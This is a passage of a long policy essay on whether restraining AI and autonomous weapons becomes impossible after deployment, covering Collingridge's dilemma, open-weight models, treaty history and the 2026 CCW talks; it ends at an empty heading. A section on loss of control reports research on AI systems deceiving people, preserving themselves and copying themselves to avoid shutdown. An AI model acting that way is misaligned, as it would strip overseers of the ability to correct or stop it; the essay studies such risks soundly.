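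Wiener thought war might be such a case. He expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. He advised being quite sure of the purpose given to any machine that people cannot interrupt, but he did not ask for a ban.

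*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, applies the same test to companies, requiring that information arrive while an intervention can still change the outcome. OpenAI gave specific time limits in August 2026. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. Whether an hour is soon enough depends on what the system can do in that time, and the hour starts only when the tools detect something.

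### Spread

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can watch how customers use it, cut off those who abuse it, repair its safeguards, or withdraw it. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves), it loses these powers over every downloaded copy. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), someone who has the weights can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into a program that acts by itself, and pass it on to others, all without the company's knowledge.

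The loss is therefore final for each copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose weights are public). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". But the total danger still depends on how many people with a copy also have the equipment and the wish to do harm with it.

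*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a serious case against restricting such models. It argues that closing access would by itself only move the problem to places that governments cannot easily see. Weights are files that anyone can send anywhere instantly, which makes them more like encryption software than uranium centrifuges. The paper proposes instead that governments supervise computer hardware, which inspectors can find, under a system modelled on nuclear inspections. But it adds that the time to set this up is running out as models become easier to run and share. Both sides of the dispute therefore have a too-late argument, one about publishing weights and the other about supervising hardware.

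Physical weapons spread more slowly than software because somebody has to manufacture them, ship them and load them with explosives. The researchers who compared autonomous weapons to Kalashnikovs in 2015 were writing about such physical objects. Police can seize a warehouse of drones, but not every copy of the software that selects the drones' targets.

Deployment is not always the point at which it becomes too late to withdraw a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can offer it to millions of people and still withdraw it the next day. But thieves can copy a model that the company has never deployed, and the company can't withdraw their copies.

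### Entrenchment

At the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, Goose said that states needed a ban before "investments, technological momentum, and new military doctrine make it impossible to stop". Investment creates companies and officials with an interest in continuing the work. Doctrine matters because an army that has planned its battles around a weapon, and perhaps cut its number of soldiers, cannot easily give it up. Human Rights Watch also mentioned rivalry between states, as Sharkey had.

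David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, studied entrenchment in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He thought its main cause was that technologies come to depend on each other, so that changing one means changing many. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train that can only follow its track. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list further obstacles he identified. Competitors all try to improve the same technology instead of looking for alternatives, and experts defend the technology they have built their careers on. A project is also harder to change if it takes many years to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure.

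By these measures, a small armed drone should be much easier to give up than a nuclear power station. It is cheap and quick to replace, and an army can stop buying it without losing a large investment. But the same qualities help it spread. A government worried about cheap drones should therefore focus more on the spread of copies than on sunk costs, while sunk costs should be the greater concern for air defences built into its warships. Doctrine and rivalry could still make either weapon hard to give up.

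Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", using electricity as an example. Planners forecast rising demand and build extra power stations just in case. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast appears to have been right. An arms race can work similarly if each side builds weapons in case the other does, then points to the other's weapons as proof that it was right.

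Entrenchment is a matter of degree, and people sometimes overcome it. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which compares forty years of environmental and safety regulation with Collingridge's theory, points out that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up. Advocates of pollution controls often lost the first political fights. Growing traffic then made it easier to show that controls were needed, and engineers' improvements to the equipment helped show that they were affordable.

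### Recognition

Governments also act late because they don't see the harm until it has happened, as Elon Musk argued in a 2017 speech about AI. Even then they may not know what caused it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of Los Angeles, where the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced smog to car exhaust only in the 1950s. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in older refrigerators and spray cans, seemed harmless until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. By the time of these discoveries, cars and chlorofluorocarbons were already in very wide use. Such findings are uncertain at first, and honest scientific doubt gets mixed with objections from companies that stand to lose money.

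Recognition affects whether people want to act, while entrenchment affects whether they can. A delay in recognition, however long, becomes final only if the damage is irreversible by the time anyone notices. The same article accepts that late regulation of pollution counts as a success only if nature can withstand the damage without suddenly collapsing while regulators catch up. If an autonomous weapon attacked a crowded bus by mistake, it would be a terrible warning, but governments could still respond, whereas in some scenarios for advanced AI nobody would be able to.

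The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may therefore adopt useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the risks.

For the worst risks, conclusive evidence may come too late. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of whether AI systems deceive people, try to preserve themselves or have other properties that could make them hard to control. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. None of the studies did well on external validity, so their findings may not hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible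 researchers cannot do much better when studying the most dangerous properties. If so, a regulator who demands the same standard of proof for every risk will wait longest for evidence on the risks that are most dangerous to test. The studies also covered only systems available up to mid-2025, so the evidence was already out of date when the review appeared.

### Loss of control

Wiener also saw a problem that slowing the machines down would not solve. People want machines to be both intelligent and obedient, as slaveholders wanted their slaves to be, but he thought complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He imagined that many clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome had dominated less intelligent masters.

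Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". This fairly answers the fear that machines will develop hostile intentions of their own, but it does not address the bottle factory, which can ruin its owner without having a will.

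Samuel also concedes a good deal with the words "subsidiary intentions". As Uuk and colleagues summarise it, the modern argument that a machine might resist correction is that a system pursuing almost any goal will tend to gather resources, protect itself and avoid interference, because these help it reach the goal. On this view, a machine could acquire a wish to survive without a programmer giving it one, as a subsidiary intention of the kind Samuel described.

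A simple example is a model that copies itself to other computers, so that switching off the original makes no difference. Uuk and colleagues found two studies of whether AI systems can do this, with conflicting results, and rated the ability "speculative". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but that they were improving in relevant areas. It defines loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

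Whether loss of control is final depends partly on how people use the term. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction, and is the only degree that makes restraint impossible.

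*Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes another disagreement, about how control is lost. Earlier writers on AI safety, such as Stuart Russell, treated loss of control as a threshold that a capable system either crosses or does not. Others think it can build up gradually, as people come to depend on AI systems and stop taking part in important decisions. This can happen without any system resisting human control. People could still switch the systems off but could no longer manage without them, which is an extreme form of entrenchment.

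If a system might prevent its own correction, even restraint before deployment may be too late. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI warned in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* of growing risks from developing and testing models inside the company. OpenAI could still pause its training, so it had not lost control in the strict sense. But a rule that applied only when a model went on sale would not have covered the problem.

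### Collingridge's dilemma

Recognition and entrenchment together produce the best-known puzzle about controlling technology, which Collingridge set out in 1980. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes a short version: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

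Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would still have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Decades later the problems were plain, but the car was very hard to change. Collingridge thought that to avoid a technology's bad effects, a society had to know about them while it could still act on them, which seldom happened.

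People who say it will soon be too late often cite this dilemma. It supports their claim that late control is difficult, but it also implies that they do not yet know enough to control the technology well, which is what their opponents say. The encyclopedia entry *Collingridge dilemma* quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who reads into the dilemma an "implicit solution" of preemptively controlling technologies while they are young, though Collingridge himself drew a different conclusion.

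### Decisions that are easy to correct

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma. Governments can try to predict what a technology will do, or they can keep their rules flexible enough to change as they learn. Collingridge had no faith in prediction. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thought people can never prove a decision right in advance, and he believed they make early decisions about technology in ignorance, without even reliable probabilities. He concluded that mistakes are certain and that it is sensible to make decisions that are easy to correct.

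In the definition Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, if the mistake costs little, and if they can remedy it quickly and cheaply. In practice this means keeping several technologies available, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and avoiding projects with high fixed costs. Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. A large power station may produce cheaper electricity than many small ones, so a society that builds the small ones pays extra to be able to change its plans later.

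For autonomous weapons, his test would favour small purchases, weapons that crews can also operate by hand, and armies that keep training soldiers to do the job the weapons do. It would also favour rules that expire or come up for regular review, such as the national moratoria that Christof Heyns proposed in 2013. Human Rights Watch welcomed the Pentagon's 2012 directive as, in effect, a moratorium of up to ten years. A permanent treaty does less well on this test if its signatories find they have banned the wrong thing and cannot agree to amend it.

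The test gives a clearer answer for an AI model. A company that keeps the weights private can publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are public. Withholding them is therefore easier to correct, though not necessarily better, since public weights benefit research, privacy and less widely spoken languages.

Croy found a flaw in the remedy of staying flexible. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. A developer has to decide how much flexibility to build in, which requires some idea of which mistakes are likely and how bad they will be. Collingridge had already argued that people can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system alone, without knowing how it will interact with the world. Croy answered that this does not show the flexibility to be worthwhile, because the mistakes might turn out to be trivial.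 A less flexible approach may be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the race to the moon or the search for an AIDS treatment.

Croy made the more modest proposal that some of the options people develop should be easy to correct. He also doubted that ignorance is ever as complete as Collingridge supposed. By 1990 people could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the petrol car, because they had long experience of cars. The same is partly true of autonomous weapons, since armies have used mines and homing missiles for decades, and lawyers know what happens when a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Liebert and Schmidt add that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late", and that his criteria are so strict that people who took them seriously might stop developing new technologies at all.

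### The precautionary principle

Many people confuse Collingridge's remedy with the precautionary principle. The best-known version of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require the developer to show that a new technology is safe before anyone may use it.

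Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, governments do not need certainty before they act against damage that might be permanent, but the principle does not specify what they should do. Collingridge addressed that choice. When the evidence is poor, he recommended whatever people could most easily reverse. A government could follow both by adopting a temporary measure on incomplete evidence. But a permanent ban might satisfy the principle and fail Collingridge's test. Stronger versions of the principle might also forbid a cautious trial of the technology that his test would allow.

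One critic, quoted in the *Collingridge dilemma* entry, complains that the principle stops technological progress because it "leads in no direction at all". The complaint has some merit against the stronger versions, because nobody can prove that a new technology will never do harm, and refusing one also carries risks. A state that gives up an accurate weapon may use a less accurate one. The Rio version is harder to dismiss because it requires only cost-effective measures. Uuk and colleagues apply the principle to loss of control and conclude that governments should pay for better evaluations, without calling for a ban or "short-term alarm".

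### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in place, the too-late argument comes down to four premises:

- P1: Without restraint, the machines will do grave harm.
- P2: Restraint after deployment is much less likely to work than restraint before it.
- P3: People know enough now to write a well-aimed rule.
- P4: An early rule would hold, at an acceptable cost.

The mechanisms described above mostly support P2. None of them supports P3, and the recognition mechanism counts against it, because people who cannot foresee a harm will struggle to write a rule against it. Campaigners can reply that they need to know only the kind of harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* partly supports this reply. Regulators have often dealt well with new technologies whose dangers were familiar, but have had much more trouble with dangers that scientists had only just discovered.

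The same article warns about technologies with vague boundaries, including artificial intelligence. A single name can cover many activities with different risks, so a rule based on the name may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. Autonomous weapons are a narrower category than AI, which should make P3 easier to defend for weapons. But states needed more than twelve years of talks to agree even on a description of them.

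P2 and P4 can also conflict. If rivalry is so strong that no state will give up its autonomous weapons after deployment, it may also stop states from agreeing to a ban beforehand. If governments never act until they have seen deaths, they are unlikely to act on a forecast. Anyone who uses these mechanisms to show that late restraint will fail therefore has to explain why early restraint would not fail for the same reason. Entrenchment best explains the difference, because before deployment the companies that would lobby for the weapon do not yet exist and armies do not yet depend on it.

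As an illustration, let p be the chance that the machines will do grave harm if nobody restrains them, and H the size of that harm. Let e be the chance that early restraint prevents it, q the chance that late restraint does, and c the added burden of acting early. If governments wait, the expected harm is p(1 − q)H. If they act early, it is p(1 − e)H, but they also bear c. Acting early is therefore better if p(e − q)H is greater than c.

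Suppose p is 0.3, H is 100 and c is 5. The table shows how the answer changes with the two chances of success.

| Chance that early restraint works (e) | Chance that late restraint works (q) | Expected harm avoided by acting early | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 12 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 9 | Yes |

In the third row, late restraint is almost hopeless, but early restraint is not worthwhile because it is almost hopeless too. In the last row, late restraint would probably work, but early restraint is so much better that it is still worthwhile. Showing that q is low is therefore not enough. The argument works only if e is sufficiently higher than q, which with these figures means by more than about 0.17.

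The gap also determines how confident someone must be in P1 to justify acting early. If e is 0.5 and q is 0.1, acting early is worthwhile as long as the chance of grave harm is above one in eight. If q is 0.4, that chance has to be above one in two. People who disagree about whether to ban autonomous weapons may therefore agree about how dangerous the weapons are, and differ only about whether governments could still control them later.

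Because late restraint may arrive after much of the damage is done, q should count only the harm it would still prevent. If late restraint has a 0.4 chance of working but comes when half the harm has already happened, q should be 0.2, and the gain from acting early in the second row rises from 3 to 9. The value of e should also include the chance of trying again if an early rule fails. If a second attempt had its own independent 0.4 chance of success, e would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and the gain would again be 9. Real attempts are seldom independent, though, because a state that wrecks the first treaty can usually wreck the second.

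A bad rule weakens the case for acting early, because e falls if the rule misses the dangerous weapons and c rises if it blocks useful ones. The formula is especially sensitive to guesswork when H is very large. If H stands for human extinction, even a tiny gap between e and q can appear to justify almost any value of c, so it matters a great deal whether the gap is real. If e is no higher than q, acting early gains nothing, however large H is.

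## Does deployment close the door?

Armies had laid antipersonnel landmines for decades when 122 governments signed a treaty banning them in December 1997. Cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, dated from the Second World War, and states signed a treaty banning them in 2008. Both treaties count against P2, the premise that restraint after deployment is much less likely to work than restraint before it. By contrast, states began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, before anyone had reported small drones picking their own targets in a war, yet they still had no binding rule by December 2026.

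### Banning weapons already in use

States first tried to deal with landmines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). At its first review conference, in 1995 and 1996, they agreed only on restrictions, with different rules for "smart" mines, which disable themselves after a time, and "dumb" ones, which don't. A group of governments led by Canada, together with a coalition of charities, thought these restrictions too weak, so they negotiated their own treaty outside the CCW in little more than a year. Their procedure allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so a state that wanted to keep its mines could refuse to sign but could not stop the others. When the CCW failed to agree on cluster munitions a decade later, Norway led a second group that negotiated outside it in the same way.

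The campaigners had evidence from years of use. Mines went on maiming farmers and children long after the wars had ended, and survivors, surgeons and deminers could describe the injuries to parliaments. The legal argument was simple too, because a mine explodes under whoever steps on it and so cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Most of the signatories could probably defend themselves without mines, so few officials or companies had strong reasons to fight to keep them.

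The largest military powers stayed out of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. LRT (2025), Lithuania's public broadcaster, lists China, Russia, the United States, India and Pakistan as non-members of the landmine treaty, and the American Society of International Law (ASIL) adds Israel. None of the six has joined the cluster munitions treaty either. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions in their current war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

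The landmine treaty may still have influenced states that refused to join it. President Bill Clinton championed a ban early on, but the United States stayed out because it wanted to keep mines for the defence of South Korea. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that in the decades that followed, the United States made no new antipersonnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and led the world in funding mine clearance. It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused, since American forces may have had little use for mines in those years.

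This restraint was only a policy, which any president could change. In late 2024 Joe Biden's administration promised antipersonnel mines to Ukraine as a "limited exception". On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled Biden's restrictive 2022 policy. Commanders may now decide where and when to use "non-persistent" mines, which the treaty bans even though they stop working after a time.

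### Five states leave the landmine treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania formally notified the UN on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Finland and Poland gave notice later that summer. Withdrawal takes six months, so the Baltic states left on 27 December. Finland's waiting period ended on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February, according to dates from MAG, a mine-clearance charity. Abramson calls these five withdrawals the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, which ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, calls unprecedented.

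All five countries border Russia and gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Ukraine, which is also a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country withdraw during a war.

Human Rights Watch objected that the withdrawals put civilians at unnecessary risk. A commentary on ReliefWeb argued that the governments mainly wanted to show they would do everything possible to defend themselves, and that mines might harm their own citizens more than an enemy. But the plans are more than symbolic, since Finland, Lithuania and Poland intend to manufacture mines, and a Lithuanian deputy defence minister, quoted by LRT, spoke of ordering tens of thousands of antipersonnel mines.

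These exits are better evidence about P4, the premise that an early rule would hold, than about P2 and the disadvantages of acting late. Although the ban was adopted after deployment, the five states left because they felt threatened, not because they had never managed to give up mines. They had lived without them for years, and some now have to start producing them again. Fear of Russia would have put the same strain on a treaty adopted before anyone had laid a mine, and its members could have left just as easily.

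They also involve five of 166 members. The ban still binds the great majority. States adopted it nearly thirty years ago, long after armies first used the weapon.

### Talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2025

CCW members held three informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016. After the third, Frank Sauer, a political scientist at Bundeswehr University Munich, argued in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016) that it was time to ban the weapons. Sauer belongs to the committee for robot arms control that Noel Sharkey helped to found. In December 2016, CCW members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017.

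The group's main early product was a list of eleven guiding principles, which CCW members endorsed in 2019. The list says that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should check whether a new weapon is lawful. It also mentions the danger that terrorists might acquire such weapons or hackers might take them over, and says that diplomats should not describe the machines as if they were human. The principles created no new obligations, so a state could endorse all of them and still build the weapons it had planned.

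At the sixth review conference, in December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Russia and the United States were among those opposed, and the group only got more time for discussion. In 2023 the members asked it to work out elements of "an instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a resolution can pass by majority vote. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In December 2024 the Assembly passed another resolution, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, which arranged consultations in New York. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so they put pressure on the states that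 build the weapons but don't bind them.

### The review conference of November 2026

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as his deadline. In August, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". The expert group's September report, which the United States and Russia had helped to weaken, was a poor start. The safeguards they removed included provisions on ethics and oversight, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026).

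On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Magnus Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution, though that text asked for much less.

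The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with two proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal in the first days of the conference.

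Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept observers, including the European Union, out of the room. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Russian diplomats argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and, according to Jurist, cited an earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against the defence interests of states. Supporters of a treaty replied that the laws of war were not designed for targeting decisions made by machines.

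Over the last two days, the majority made concessions almost word by word. The table follows the account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
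| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States will choose between the two only when the draft is finished, and any state can block the binding version. A Brazilian diplomat said the countries seeking rules had softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing.

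The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The mandate does at least require a draft, but a state that objected to the word "negotiate" in 2026 has given no sign that it will accept a binding text in 2028.

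### Use in war

While the diplomats talked, armed forces brought more autonomy into combat, most clearly in air defence. In January 2024 the American destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a missile that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired at it. The Phalanx is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, and hardly anyone in Geneva objects to this use of it.

The most famous report of a killer robot in action is much weaker evidence. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces of the Tripoli government had attacked the retreating troops of the rebel commander Khalifa Haftar a year earlier. The panel said that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the troops. It said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

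The panel established that Kargu-2s were in Libya and described what they could do, but it did not identify a strike in which one had selected its target without an operator, or anyone killed in such a strike. Newspapers soon reported, however, that a drone had killed people autonomously for the first time. The manufacturer said that an operator has to select the target. An autonomous attack may have taken place, but nobody has publicly shown that one did.

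The evidence from the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh has a similar gap. Azerbaijan used the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition related to the Harpy. The Harop can home in on radar emissions by itself, or an operator can watch through its camera and pick the target. The public record seldom shows which method a crew used in a particular strike.

In Ukraine, jamming has given both armies a strong reason to want autonomy, because a drone without it is useless once it loses its radio link. It is well established that both sides use drones that stay locked on a target after an operator has chosen it, but the Pentagon would call these semi-autonomous. There are also reports of drones that find targets themselves. The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its drones had carried out some attacks without an operator, and Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the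 V2U, could select its own targets. Neither claim settles the matter, because Saker has drones to sell and Ukraine has an interest in making its enemy's weapons sound alarming. Video of a strike seldom helps, because a drone flies into a vehicle the same way whether the drone or its operator chose the target.

Stanciuc reports that campaigners say armies have tested or used killer robots in Gaza and Ukraine. The best-known accusation about Gaza concerns software that recommends targets to officers, and such software is not by itself an autonomous weapon.

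Autonomous air defence has been in service for decades, while cheap drones that hunt vehicles or people are probably just coming into use. ABC News reports that even activists describe the use of drones that strike independently as limited to "some select instances". Sharkey predicted in 2008 that autonomous weapons would arrive piecemeal and that there might never be an obvious moment to object, and this is roughly what happened.

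### From preventing to regulating

In 2012 Human Rights Watch asked states to prohibit the development, production and use of weapons that it said did not yet exist. Its *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) still called them "the number one future threat to civilians". In the same period Lawfare, an American website on law and security, described the campaign as one for a preemptive ban.

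The campaign's demands first became more detailed and later less ambitious. In November 2019 it published elements for a treaty that combined prohibitions with a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, calls for new international law "to ensure human control over force", though its website still has a petition for a treaty "banning killer robots".

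The tense also changed. In Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, the campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, says that autonomous weapons technology "is being deployed on the battlefield". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned of civilians left "dangerously exposed to rapidly advancing military technologies". The Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026) has "prevent" in its title, while the ICRC (2026) working paper of August proposes an instrument to "regulate" the weapons. Regulation is not necessarily a retreat from prevention, because the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and restrict the others.

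The deadline has moved too. At first campaigners wanted states to act before the weapons existed. By November 2026, ABC News reports, Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups were urging states to act before the weapons became too common to regulate easily. A sceptic can fairly object that a deadline can't be tested if it moves whenever states miss it. But the groups could have been right both times. If the main danger is the spread of cheap copies, a rule adopted when armies have hundreds of these weapons may still do much more than one adopted when they have millions.

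### Why the talks stalled

The weapons were already in use when the talks began, but this may not explain the stalemate. More than twenty states own the Phalanx and would not give up a gun that protects their sailors from missiles, but a treaty could easily exempt it, as the open letter of 2015 tried to do. The opposition to a treaty also began before the newer weapons were well established in any army. The United States had resisted a treaty for years before the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, so the command cannot explain that resistance. It will, however, give many officers a professional interest in these weapons, which may make the policy harder to change.

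The consensus rule matters more, because states could have given the expert group a much stronger mandate in November if a majority had been enough. The CCW has not adopted a protocol since 2003, which suggests the difficulty is not limited to autonomous weapons. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer also considers the CCW a particularly difficult place to make human control a legal duty, though he thinks multilateral regulation is feasible.

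Yet the consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, because it also blocked a landmine ban in the same forum, and supporters of that ban walked out. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations. They have so far chosen to stay, probably because they want the countries building the weapons to join the treaty. Some may also doubt how large their coalition is. The 163 votes in October were for "an instrument", which need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding one, or were at least open to it, as Jurist describes the count. The two figures cover different groups of states, since some UN members have not joined the CCW, but the gap is still large.

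Russia and the United States have military reasons to block a ban, since both want freedom to develop the weapons and each has reason to fear that the other would ignore a ban. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. If the supporters left the CCW, they might therefore get a treaty that most of the countries likely to use the weapons first would not join.

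The landmine treaty was worth having without the great powers because many of the countries where mines killed people were willing to join. But at this stage, the states most likely to field autonomous weapons in large numbers are mostly the ones that object to a treaty, so a ban among the others would not directly restrict those states' weapons. It might still make such weapons less acceptable, as the landmine treaty seems to have done for mines.

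Elvira Rosert, a political scientist in Hamburg, and Frank Sauer put part of the blame on the campaign against killer robots. In a 2021 journal article, they compared it with the campaigns against landmines and against blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before armies had fielded them. They found that it had largely copied these earlier campaigns. It argued that the weapons could not tell civilians from soldiers, asked for a treaty banning them, and began in the CCW while keeping open the possibility of leaving.

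Rosert and Sauer thought this plan did not fit the weapon. Anyone can recognise a mine, but autonomy is something a weapon does, and the same drone may or may not do it depending on its software. According to *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary from IFSH, the Hamburg institute where Rosert works, they concluded that states cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category. It is also less certain that every autonomous weapon would break the law. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer add that the argument about civilians is awkward because it makes the weapons acceptable as soon as they can tell civilians from combatants. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) had a similar problem in the 1980s, when it relied on the claim that the software would fail.

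They proposed three changes. Campaigners should argue mainly from human dignity, saying that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. They should ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control, so that nobody has to define a class of weapons. And they should stay in the CCW but challenge its practice of deciding everything by consensus, and press for a majority vote.

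Later events allow a rough test of this diagnosis. The campaign and the Red Cross did put human control at the centre of their demands, and most of the world's governments came to support some kind of instrument. The talks still failed in November 2026, over both the word "negotiate" and any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. A better argument about dignity would probably not have helped with a delegation that reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Rosert and Sauer's advice about voting looks stronger, but the other members would have to overrule those who benefit from the veto, which nobody has yet attempted.

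Their criticism may apply better to the early years. The United States went from opposing a ban on blinding lasers to leading the support for one, so a great power's interests can change. In 2014, when relations between Washington and Moscow were less hostile than they later became, a demand for human control might have had a better chance than a demand for a ban. There is no way to know, and Russia had already annexed Crimea before the first meeting opened that May.

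### What this means for P2

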